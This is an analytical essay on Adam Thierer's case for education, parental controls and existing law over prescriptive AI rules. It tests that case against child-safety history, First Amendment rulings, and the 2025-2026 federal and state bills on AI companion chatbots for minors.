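# Adam Thierer's case for education, empowerment and user controls instead of AI mandates

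## What does Thierer propose, and why does he prefer it to rules made in advance?

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, has argued for about two decades that education, public awareness, parental and user controls, and industry practice deal with most risks of new information technology better than prescriptive rules do. He made this case about video games and social networking sites in the 2000s, and now makes it about artificial intelligence (AI). He calls his wider outlook "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) described this as a default under which people may try out new technologies and business models without asking officials first, and society deals with any problems when they appear. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which a new technology must wait until its makers show that it will not cause harm.

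Thierer has spent his career at free-market think tanks. According to Cato Unbound's *Adam Thierer* page, he directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute, then moved in 2005 to the Progress & Freedom Foundation, which he was leading when it ran out of money in 2010. He spent the next twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and joined the R Street Institute in Washington in 2022. The R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* page also lists his service on two online safety task forces, one at Harvard and one created by Congress. Digital media and communications companies partly funded the Progress & Freedom Foundation. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, lists Mercatus in its database *Working the Refs* among 58 groups that Google, Facebook and Amazon have all funded since 2015, according to the companies' own disclosures. R Street accepts no government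 funding, and Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists the Hewlett and Knight foundations as its top grant-makers. Because firms with a stake in light regulation helped fund places where Thierer developed his argument, its factual premises deserve a close look.

### Four responses to risk

The fullest statement of his reasoning is a law review article. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, placed the possible responses to a technological risk on a scale that runs from the most restrictive to the least:

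- **Prohibition** is an attempt to eliminate the risk by suppressing the technology, through product bans, information controls or censorship. Thierer identifies this response with the precautionary principle.
- **Anticipatory regulation** is his term for rules short of a ban that control a technology's use before harm occurs. Licensing, administrative rules backed by sanctions, and restrictive default settings all belong here.
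- **Resiliency** means preparing people for a risk through education, awareness, labelling and tools.
- **Adaptation** means learning to live with a risk through experience, trial and error, and social norms.

Thierer prefers resiliency measures he calls "education and empowerment," which teach people about a risk and give them the means to manage it. These range from classroom lessons to content ratings and filters. Resiliency and adaptation develop among individuals, families and companies rather than being imposed from the top down, as prohibition and anticipatory regulation are. Thierer still leaves room for public policies that support education and tools.

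Thierer classifies hammers, saws, drills and rope under adaptation, because people learn to handle such tools, partly by getting hurt. A hammer can smash a finger, and people have occasionally killed with one, yet governments neither license hammers nor require courses in their use. Uranium is at the opposite extreme. Most governments forbid private citizens to own it because unrestricted use could cause catastrophic loss of life. Thierer thinks most real disputes fall between these extremes, between anticipatory regulation and resiliency.

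Thierer uses playgrounds to illustrate resiliency. Many school and park administrators had removed climbing frames for fear of injuries and lawsuits. In response, Thierer cites Ellen Sandseter, a psychologist in Norway, who argues that children approach heights gradually and master their fear by climbing. He also cites studies in which children hurt in a fall before the age of nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers. Researchers who looked at 34 daycare centres found that stricter licensing codes had made playgrounds duller, and they warned that this could limit physical activity for some children who might have no other chance to exercise.

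The playground fits his categories only loosely. A child who climbs, falls and climbs again is learning from experience, which by his own definition is adaptation. He is similarly loose in *Planning for Hypothetical Horribles in Tech Policy Debates* (2013), a Technology Liberation Front blog post from the same year, where he uses "resiliency" for gradual adjustment through trial and error. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *How Fear Affects Policy*, a sympathetic summary of the article, treats resiliency and adaptation as complementary. People share information about good practice, others copy it, and a norm changes without regulation. Hers is probably the best reading. The distinction still matters in practice, because resiliency requires somebody to write the curriculum or build the filter in advance, whereas under pure adaptation everyone else learns from the experience of the first people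 exposed to a risk.

### The argument against acting in advance

Thierer starts with the burden of proof, an argument he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. No innovator can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, and a critic can always describe some way it might, so a law that requires such proof forbids everything new. This argument is hard to answer as an objection to the strict precautionary principle, but it is much weaker against anticipatory regulation, because a firm can meet a rule that requires a particular safeguard or a test with a stated pass mark. Sunstein himself wrote, in a passage Thierer quotes in a footnote, that a rational system of risk regulation "certainly takes precautions".

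Thierer then considers how people learn, drawing on Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Wildavsky described the precautionary approach as "trial without error" and argued that requiring people to know the result before they act would stop them from acting at all. He also argued that when new attempts become more expensive, people make fewer of them, and old hazards that a new method might have removed go on doing harm. In his view, a society that permits trials becomes safer because it gains wealth, knowledge and better ways of coping.

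Thierer's favourite example from information technology is Gmail. When Google announced the service in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to stop it from matching advertisements to the words in users' emails. Lawmakers did not intervene, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service. Thierer concludes that people adapted their expectations of privacy. The figure is good evidence that users accepted the advertising, but weaker evidence that the critics were wrong about its harm, since people can also get used to a real loss of privacy.

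Trial and error also has conditions. Thierer quotes one from the journalist Tim Harford, that people can adapt only if they trust that "the cost of failure is a cost we will be able to bear". Two more seem necessary. The error has to become apparent fairly soon, and its cause has to be clear enough for someone to correct it. The hammer meets all three conditions, since the pain is immediate and its cause is obvious. People would learn much less from a technology whose effects build up over months or look like the effects of something else, or whose harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to use it.

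Restrictions also create risks. Sunstein calls these "substitute risks", hazards that appear or grow because of a regulation, and the duller playgrounds are an example. Henry Miller and Gregory Conko, two critics of precaution whom Thierer cites, add that attention to speculative dangers draws public money away from larger, known ones. These points are true, but how much they matter depends on how much harm a rule would prevent and how much it would cause. Somebody has to estimate both, and the answer for email may differ from the answer for a medicine. Thierer's remark that new technologies "almost always" make people safer, healthier and smarter is a generalisation about the past and cannot replace that estimate.

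His next reason is practical. He expects that when officials try to restrict the flow of information, the effort will often outweigh the benefit, because digital copies cost almost nothing, storage is cheap, ordinary users produce much of the material, and decentralised networks have no central point of control. This reason depends more than his others on the kind of technology involved. It applies to files and posts that pass among millions of computers, but a service that a single company runs on its own servers, and can change for every user at once, does have a central point of control. A rule for such a service might still be unwise, but Thierer would need one of his other reasons to show it.

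Finally, Thierer separates a decision for one household from a decision for a whole society. He grants that a family's ban on a device or a type of content at home can be sensible and effective. A law imposing the same ban would suit many other families badly and would stop them from trying different approaches that everyone might learn from. This argument assumes that parents can see the risk and can act on it. Thierer concedes that most families don't use most parental controls (settings that let a parent limit, filter or monitor a child's use of a device or service). He denies that this proves a market failure, because what matters to him is that the tools exist for those who want them. That position is coherent for adults who choose for themselves, but it is harder to defend for a child whose parents never open the settings menu, since the child bears the result of what the parents did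 or failed to do.

### Technopanics and the fear of online predators

Thierer thinks fear drives much of the demand for early rules. A technopanic is an intense public fear of a new technology that is out of proportion to the evidence of harm. He derived the idea from the "moral panic", which the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied in the 1970s, and he says young people's use of a new medium usually sets one off. He attributes the exaggeration to "threat inflation", rhetoric that makes a danger look larger than a disinterested analyst would judge it to be. He blames this partly on nostalgia, the news media's preference for bad news, and interest groups that gain from alarm. He warns that repeated panics make the public distrust people who raise alarms, distract it from more serious risks, and encourage legislators to control information.

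Thierer's main child-safety example dates from 2005 and 2006, when MySpace and Facebook were growing quickly. Several state attorneys general and lawmakers called such sites a "predators' playground", where strangers could groom children for abuse or abduction. Many attorneys general endorsed mandatory age verification, which would require users to prove their age with an identity document or similar means. These fears also led to the Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006, a bill in Congress to ban access to social networking sites in publicly funded schools and libraries. It passed the House of Representatives with 410 votes but died in the Senate, and a version introduced in the next Congress never reached a floor vote. Legislators in a number of states also proposed limits on minors' access, but none became law.

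Thierer described the case for the bill as an appeal to fear. It held that predators are everywhere online and a child who uses a social network could fall into their hands, so parents, and perhaps legislators, should keep children off these sites. He then disputed the factual premise. In a 2002 study for the US Department of Justice, researchers estimated that 150,200 children had been abducted. Only 115 of those cases were the kind parents fear most, in which a complete stranger takes a child far away. Family members were responsible for the great majority. The social media researcher danah boyd, who studied teenagers on MySpace, likewise found that the public image of the risk did not match reality.

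This is persuasive about kidnapping. A bill that 410 representatives supported rested largely on a danger that the figures did not bear out. But the abduction study appeared before the sites had become popular, and Thierer himself notes flaws in its data and methods. It also counted only abductions, so the 115 would not include a child abused by an adult who won the child's trust through a website but abducted no one. Thierer accepts that some abductions followed online grooming and disputes only that they amounted to an epidemic. The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the word "technopanic" suggests. Legislators had seized on the rarest and most frightening form of a risk, and Thierer's evidence does not show how common the other forms were.

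The idea is also hard to apply while a controversy is still running, because only evidence can show that a fear is out of proportion, and everyone lacks evidence in the early years of a technology. The intensity of a fear doesn't show that it is exaggerated, since people also react intensely to real dangers. Thierer still uses the vocabulary. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), a joint post by the institute's staff, he predicted more state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and described the growing body of state AI law as a "patchwork of fear-based red tape". The predator episode is a reason to check whether such fears are inflated, but it cannot show that they are.

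### When Thierer accepts a rule or a ban

In the 2013 article, Thierer allows that anticipatory regulation, and even prohibition, may be advisable in limited circumstances. The decision has to be specific to the case, rest on evidence of clear harm or market failure, and take the costs of the rule into account. Constitutional rights may override this calculation. In his 2014 book, he puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction.

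The last part of Thierer's article turns this into a procedure. An analyst first defines the problem, then asks separately whether there is real harm or market failure. Thierer excludes unease, annoyance and "creepiness" because nobody can weigh conjectural harm against anything. He goes further than his argument requires when he writes that, however objectionable some media content or online speech may be, "none of it poses a direct threat to adults or children". Anyone who accepts that claim will find it very hard to justify a rule for a product that consists of words, such as a chatbot.

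If the analyst finds harm, the next step is to check the legal limits, chiefly the First Amendment's protection of speech, and to compare the costs and benefits of government action. Thierer counts social trade-offs as well as economic burdens among the costs, and he warns that regulators sometimes overstate the benefits. Even a proven harm does not justify a rule that would fail to reduce it. He also asks whether existing law can address the harm through contracts, property rights, or standards against fraud and harassment. His example is the Federal Trade Commission, which used its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices to obtain settlements in which Google and Facebook agreed to change their privacy practices and undergo audits for twenty years.

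Thierer next considers less restrictive alternatives. He gives priority to education and awareness, and if the government must regulate, he prefers disclosure to restriction. His example is "bill shock", the very high phone bills that some customers ran up through texts and data. After the Federal Communications Commission hinted at regulation, wireless companies devised alerts that warned customers before they exceeded their monthly limits. Thierer thinks this was better than controlling rates or billing, but he admits that the companies' concessions "weren't entirely voluntary". The admission is important because the companies acted only after a regulator had raised the prospect of stricter measures.

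Thierer says any rule that passes these steps should have its results measured regularly and should expire unless policymakers can justify keeping it. He doesn't ask for a comparable review of education, or say when a rule should replace a campaign that has failed to reduce a harm. He also gives no formula, threshold of harm or method for weighing an injury to a child against the value of a product that never reaches the market. He sets "a high bar" for claims of market failure but leaves its height to judgement, so two careful analysts could follow every step and reach opposite conclusions.

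The uranium example shows an ambiguity in Thierer's standard of evidence. Governments forbid private possession because of what could happen, without waiting for an owner to cause a disaster. In his 2014 book, Thierer demands evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" but makes an exception for a compelling case that an invention will do serious damage to society. These positions are consistent if a forecast is enough when the evidence is strong and the damage would be vast. So far he has not put advanced AI in that class. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman opposed it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

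## Which tools does he offer, and what is left for law to do?

Thierer surveyed his preferred tools in *Parental Controls and Online Child Protection*, which the Progress & Freedom Foundation published in June 2007. His announcement on the Technology Liberation Front (2007) blog listed the products it covered, including the V-chip (a component in television sets that blocks programmes by their rating), cable-box locks, console controls, web filters, monitoring software and timers. He distinguished these restrictive tools from "enabling or tailoring" ones, such as video recorders, which let parents build a library of programmes they approve of.

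The survey also covered household rules about where, when and on what conditions a child may use a device, and what is off limits. Thierer thinks such rules can work better than technology. In *Kids, Parents & Online Safety*, Thierer (2011) wrote that parents usually treat technical controls as a "backup plan". He ranked education above both household rules and technical controls, and wrote in 2007 that controls and ratings were no substitute for it.

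By version 4.0 the survey had more than 250 pages and 725 references. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Parental Controls & Online Child Protection (Version 4.0 Release)* (2009), Thierer repeated his conclusion from earlier editions that parents had never had more tools and that these were "a better, less restrictive alternative to government regulation". The number of tools does not show whether children who had them were harmed less. But "less restrictive alternative" is also a term from constitutional law, where the mere availability of a tool can decide a case.

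Congress ordered a similar review in 2008, which led to the Online Safety and Technology Working Group's *Youth Safety on a Living Internet* (2010). Thierer chaired the subcommittee on parental controls, and the members included people from Facebook, Microsoft and Comcast as well as child-safety and civil liberties groups. His subcommittee catalogued the products on the market, found no "silver bullet", and urged the government to fund education and avoid "rigid, top-down technological mandates". It did not test the products. Members had no resources for an evaluation, and officials had told them that the Paperwork Reduction Act barred them from soliciting outside input. The subcommittee's conclusions are therefore informed opinion, and not all members shared them. Jeremy Geigle of the Arizona Family Council wanted internet providers to have a duty to protect children, and Ralph Yarro of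 Think Atomic thought none of the existing controls sufficient.

### What each tool can and cannot do

Media literacy is mainly the work of teachers and parents. In his 2013 article, Thierer recommends lessons in "digital citizenship" that teach children to judge what they see, guard their personal information, treat others decently and report abuse. AI literacy adds knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and fail, and how to use them safely. Education can still help when a child uses a friend's phone, where the parents' filter does not apply. But it does not change the product itself, and the working group's education subcommittee found that nobody had adequately measured whether existing programmes worked.

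Awareness campaigns, usually run by a public agency or charity, also reach parents. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Perils of Mandatory Parental Controls and Restrictive Defaults* (2008), Thierer cited campaigns on forest fires, litter and seat belts as models. Seat belts are an awkward choice because federal rules have made car manufacturers install them since 1968 and nearly every state requires people to wear them, so the campaigns are not the only reason people use them. Campaigns also work best with short advice that suits everyone, such as "buckle up", while good advice about an AI system depends more on the child's age and what the child uses it for.

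Labels and ratings tell a parent what a product contains before a child uses it. Industry bodies usually issue them, as the Entertainment Software Rating Board does for video games, and a console can then block games above a chosen rating. Somebody has to examine the content first, and the working group noted that material made by users typically has no rating. AI output is harder to rate because the system writes something new for each user. A label could describe a chatbot's features and policies, but not the conversation a child will have with it. Even ITIF, a Washington technology think tank whose position is close to Thierer's, advises legislators not to rely on warning labels to teach chatbot users about harms.

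Companies build parental and user controls, and parents or users decide whether to switch them on. Filters block material, monitors report what a child does, and timers limit use. In *6 Ways Conservatives Betray Their First Principles with Online Child Safety Regulations* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer compared controls to "helpful speed bumps or emergency alerts". He favoured monitoring that prompts conversation and relaxes as a child grows up.

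Whoever sets a filter must also choose between letting some harmful material through and blocking a great deal that is harmless, as the National Academies explained. An older blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) reported that using filters was not associated with less exposure to online risk. This doesn't prove that filters are useless, since the post suggested that the children who need them may not be the ones who get them.

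Industry best practices are the steps companies take on their own, such as codes of conduct, careful default settings and ways to report abuse. The working group called for "safety by design", which means building safety tools into new products from the start. Such steps reach every user, but companies can abandon them. Thierer himself warned in 2008 that heavy regulation might lead companies to drop their voluntary ratings and controls, since "there is no reason they couldn't be abandoned tomorrow".

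### The layered approach

Thierer does not expect any one of these tools to be enough. In 2013 he called their combination a "layered approach", and by 2022 he had reduced it to three Es, which were empowerment of parents, education of youth, and enforcement of existing laws. He noted that six online safety task forces between 2000 and 2010 had all recommended some version of it. Their agreement is some evidence for the approach, though he sat on two of the six. The working group borrowed a comparison from a 2002 National Research Council study, in which a fence around a swimming pool protects children but cannot replace teaching them to swim.

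Layers of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. If a filter misses something, a child who has talked with a parent about such material may still know what to do. But several of Thierer's layers depend on the same parent, who makes the rules, holds the conversation and switches on the controls. If that parent is absent, overwhelmed or unsafe, those layers can all fail together. The Harvard task force said in 2008 that home filters cannot protect at-risk children whose parents are not actively involved. Patricia Vance, who ran the video game ratings board, told the 2010 working group that no set of tools would close the gap between households that care about being proactive and those that don't. Children in households that don't are left with school, the company's own practices and the law.

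### What government may do

Thierer's approach therefore still leaves a role for law. He wants government to fund and spread education and publish guidance. His 2013 example was OnGuard Online, a website where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies explained online threats. Federal policy on AI has moved in a similar direction. According to Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), a federal framework favours "non-regulatory methods" of adding AI training to existing education and workforce programmes. In its AI action plan, the administration also urged the Treasury to clarify that AI literacy programmes count as educational assistance for tax purposes.

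The third E, enforcement, relies on after-the-fact remedies, which apply once harm has occurred. In May 2025, Thierer, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee that existing law could already deal with harms from AI. He named these remedies, along with "a wide variety of other consumer protections":

- Laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which the FTC used against Google and Facebook, also have state versions that attorneys general enforce.
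- Civil rights laws forbid discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, including when a company uses software to make the decision.
- Recall authority lets regulators have a dangerous product withdrawn or repaired.
- Product defects law lets an injured person sue over a flawed design or a missing warning.
- Common law remedies, such as suits for negligence, rest on past court decisions rather than on a statute.

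In support, Thierer cited a joint statement from the heads of four federal enforcement agencies and a 2024 notice in which the Massachusetts attorney general said that existing consumer protection law applies to AI systems. These statements show that officials believe they have authority over AI, but not that the law covers every harm. For example, product defect law developed around physical goods, and lawyers dispute how far it applies to software and the words it produces.

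These remedies may also prevent some harm, because the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful. But the threat works only if injured people can find out what happened, prove the cause and afford to sue. Thierer is also uneasy about litigation. One of his six complaints in 2022 was that new child-safety bills would encourage "frivolous lawsuits" and enrich trial lawyers. He can consistently accept old grounds for suing and oppose new ones, but his approach relies more on trial lawyers as it reduces the role of regulators.

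### The case for a national framework

Thierer wants Congress, not the states, to set most AI policy. This would involve preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In his May testimony he supported a moratorium on state AI regulation, which he called a "learning period". The moratorium would still have let states pass technology-neutral laws that did not interfere with interstate commerce in AI. The proposal failed that summer. In *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) told another House subcommittee in September that Congress could try again to pass a moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law.

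He proposed that Congress override state rules for the most advanced models and leave their safety and security to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias while a system is in development. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general laws and set policy for its use in their own police forces, schools and elections. Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements or tailored liability.

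Thierer suggested that the two federal bodies lead a working group to develop common standards and definitions for state child safety laws. He did not ask Congress to override every such law. If states took the lead, he wanted them to be encouraged to consider AI training and education first.

His main reason is the burden of conflicting rules. More than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, he said, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. A small company might have to study them all itself, while a large one could hire lawyers. The figures exaggerate the burden, since most bills never become law, but Thierer could also quote Democratic governors who shared his worry. Jared Polis of Colorado had signed a broad AI law and then asked Congress to preempt it. Thierer had made a similar argument earlier at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, where he and Szoka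 argued that state laws to expand children's online privacy rules would probably violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade.

Preempting state laws is in tension with Thierer's praise of trial and error, because fifty states can try more policies than one Congress. He answers that state experimentation fails when one or two large states in effect set the rule for everyone. That argument is good for advanced models, which a company builds once for the whole country, but weaker for a rule that a company can apply to users in one state without changing the product elsewhere.

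### Why the tools matter in court

The tools also matter under the First Amendment because they can be less restrictive alternatives to regulation. When a law restricts speech because of its content, US courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive means of serving it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent material online, saying that the burden on adults was unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective". Peters, the president of the campaign group Morality in Media, quotes this passage.

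*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned sexually explicit television channels whose scrambled pictures sometimes leaked to homes that had not subscribed. Congress had told cable operators to block these channels completely or show them only late at night. A separate provision required operators to block any channel for free if a household asked. Fewer than one household in 200 had asked. The Court still struck down the general rule, by five votes to four, because the government had not proved that blocking on request would fail if parents knew about it. The ruling comes close to Thierer's view that the availability of a tool matters more than how many people use it.

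After *Reno*, Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which threatened commercial websites with criminal penalties for material harmful to minors but gave them a defence if they checked visitors' ages. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. Filters could also block foreign sites, and adults could turn them off. After a trial, the lower courts struck the law down. The ACLU later said that it had never endorsed filters and had cited them only as evidence that the government had not met its burden. A court can therefore accept a tool as an alternative without finding that it protects children well.

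In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, partly because the industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents. California said its law supported parents' authority. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that such laws "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto", a line quoted in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Bipartisan Consensus to Hyper-Regulate the Internet*. Later that year, in the Technology Liberation Front's *What Explains the Decline in Internet Safety Legislation / Online Content Regulation?*, Thierer suggested that repeated defeats in court had discouraged lawmakers from trying again.

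*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) weakened this argument for one kind of law. Texas had required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test that does not require the least restrictive means. A website can no longer defeat such a law by showing that parents could install a filter.

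*Paxton* rested on the states' power to keep minors from seeing sexual material they have no constitutional right to see. The Court did not overrule *Brown*, which protects minors' access to most other speech. Some advocates of regulation read *Paxton* more broadly. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the decision and other recent cases leave room for age verification and parental oversight on chatbots. Thayer's *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products* defends age checks by app stores under a bill that Thayer's organisation helped design. Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* that he expects a wave of First Amendment challenges to the stricter chatbot laws, and he thinks courts will need years to settle them. After *Paxton*, his constitutional argument is stronger against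 laws that restrict ordinary conversation than against laws that cover only pornography.

### Where a tool becomes a mandate

A company may offer a filter because customers want one or because a law requires it. A stricter law may require the filter to be on by default, and a still stricter one may make every user prove their age. Thierer favours the voluntary arrangement, but some of his best examples depend on a legal duty. In 1996 Congress required new television sets to include the V-chip, and the less restrictive alternative in *Playboy* was a provision requiring cable operators to block channels on request. A duty to offer a tool can therefore be compatible with parental choice. In 2008 Thierer called such a duty largely unnecessary, since most devices already had controls, and warned that it might lock in inferior technology.

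He objects far more strongly to mandatory restrictive defaults. About 68 percent of American homes had no children in 2008, so most buyers would have had to unlock their own devices. He predicted that parents would buy unlocked versions, that children would crack the locked ones, and that companies facing annoyed customers would invest less in controls. Parents might also trust the filter and stop paying attention. These predictions are reasonable for a television that a whole family shares, but they apply less to a service with separate accounts, which can restrict only children's accounts if it knows which ones they are.

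In a talk published on the Technology Liberation Front in 2011, Thierer acknowledged that most people keep default settings. He still wanted companies to choose the defaults, under pressure from parents and the press, because experiments with different defaults show what families value. He made an exception for the gravest risks, saying that child pornography and online child abuse may demand prohibition.

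Voluntary ratings inform parents, but they can also become mandates. A law that punishes a shop for ignoring a rating gives a private body's opinion legal force. Thierer counted about a dozen cases in which courts refused to allow this. The same dispute has now reached AI. In July 2026 the civil liberties group EFF objected that a bill in Congress, the CHATBOT Act, would make companies build parental monitoring systems to a federal design.

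## What would the approach mean for children who use AI companions and chatbots?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It is hard to say how many teenagers have one, because the best-known figures cover chatbots in general. According to the findings in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), about two-thirds of teenagers used AI chatbots in 2025, and roughly a quarter used them daily. Axios cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about three in ten teenage chatbot users used them every day, which would be only about a fifth of all teenagers. Axios also cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on media, in which seven in ten teenagers had used generative AI, a category that includes image generators.

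Over half of US teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, according to a February 2026 Pew survey cited by the Cato Institute (2026). According to the Senate findings, a third of teenagers have chosen an AI companion over a human for a serious conversation. But that figure doesn't distinguish teenagers who did this once from those who do it every night, and the findings don't define "companion". The definition matters for policy because a law aimed at companion apps misses teenagers who confide in a general assistant, while a law aimed at all chatbots also restricts help with homework.

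### What Thierer and R Street have said

In his best-known remark on the subject, republished by the R Street Institute, Thierer predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies across the nation", which would limit competition, innovation and speech. He did not say there what companies or parents should do about AI companions, so readers have to infer from his general principles what his approach would mean for a particular teenager.

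The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* opposes a Senate bill to keep minors off AI companions, arguing that parents and caregivers know best how much access and supervision their child needs. It says government should supply information instead, and recommends two measures. The AWARE Act, a bill by Representative Erin Houchin, would have the FTC produce educational material on companion chatbots. Idaho's SB 1227 directs public schools to set guidelines for teaching pupils what generative AI is, how it works and how to use it safely, and provides resources for parents.

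Both recommendations fit Thierer's preference for education, but legislators seem to regard education as an addition to mandates rather than an alternative. Idaho has also passed a companion chatbot law, which takes effect in 2027. The AWARE Act passed the House in June 2026 as part of the KIDS Act, a package that also includes Houchin's own bill to regulate chatbots.

In the R Street Institute's *Beyond the Screen* (2026), Fito Akinrinade argues that restrictions would hurt disabled students most. A chatbot can summarise a difficult text or adjust its reading level for a student with dyslexia, and it can break an assignment into manageable steps for a student with ADHD. Because these benefits come mainly from general assistants and study tools, they are a strong argument against banning all chatbots but a much weaker one against banning simulated friends.

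### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. R Street published an article criticizing the first version, which would have required age verification for nearly every chatbot. The article quoted only half of the bill's definition of a companion, the part about "adaptive, human-like responses". It left out the requirement that the product be designed to simulate friendship, therapy or a similar relationship, which made the bill's ban on companions look broader than it was. Lawmakers later narrowed the age checks to companions, though EFF still opposes the bill.

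The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would work as follows:

- **Age checks.** A company must freeze existing companion accounts until it has verified that each user is an adult. It may use an identity document, a credit card, age data from an app store or another reliable method, but a typed birth date is not enough.
- **The ban.** No one under 18 may use a companion. The bill gives parents no way to consent.
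- **Notices.** Every chatbot, including a general one, must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. It must not pose as a licensed professional.
- **Penalties.** A company that breaks the age-check, notice or access rules faces civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. The same maximum applies to new criminal offences, such as knowingly offering a chatbot that induces minors to commit suicide.

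In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Moore's office, the House sponsors justify their bill by citing an American Psychological Association advisory, which warned that adolescents may struggle to distinguish a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding. One sponsor, Representative Valerie Foushee, said that people under 18 should not be able to interact with AI chatbots at all, which goes well beyond the bill. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Josh Hawley's office, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. The committee sent it to the full Senate in May.

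As introduced in April by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would require parents to decide about their children's chatbot use. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account". For a teenager aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent, obtain the parent's consent and offer a family account. Through that account, the parent could limit time, switch off rewards and notifications, decide how long the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, and read full transcripts of the teenager's conversations with it. If the parent consented but declined the family account, the company would have to fix the main safety settings at their most protective level. It is unclear how this would apply to time limits, since the most protective limit, read literally, would allow no use.

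The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on August 5. Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026) reports that, according to Cruz, the bill also requires companies to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and notify the parent if there is a family account. Cruz planned to seek a vote in the full Senate and to negotiate with the House over its KIDS Act. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the two chambers' versions of some measures differ. Any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

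### The state companion laws

States have moved faster, and by September 2026 twelve had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

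All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that user to help. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) explains that California's SB 243, in force since the start of 2026, also requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued.

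Ten of the twelve, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, impose extra duties when the user is a minor. Companies must generally take reasonable measures to block sexual content, prevent emotional manipulation and avoid rewards that keep the child talking, and must give parents controls over privacy and screen time. Most of these duties apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. New York may go further. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), its legislature voted in June for a separate bill that would bar companions for under-18s and let the attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation.

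Thierer's forecast was partly right, because the laws do differ in ways that matter to companies. Five cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots that act like people and sustain a relationship over time. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a chatbot can produce a huge range of replies, this rule may effectively ban some products. But "conflicting" overstates the problem, because a company can usually meet every state's disclosure and crisis referral rules by following the strictest law, though at some cost.

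### Would Congress override these laws?

Thierer's preemption proposal would not have overridden every state child safety law, and the two main chatbot bills are also cautious about preemption. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law at least as protective as its own terms. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* criticizes this because companies would face both a federal ban and the existing patchwork of state laws.

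The CHATBOT Act, as introduced, would override a state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly lets states give greater protection to "children". But the bill defines a child as someone under 13, so this clause does not clearly protect stricter state laws for teenagers. A company could argue that a state ban on companions for 15-year-olds conflicts with a federal law that lets their parents consent.

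Child safety measures have also become part of broader AI proposals. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported in June that the administration was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws. Under that deal, anyone who shares Thierer's views would get the national framework he wants but would also have to accept mandates he has spent years opposing.

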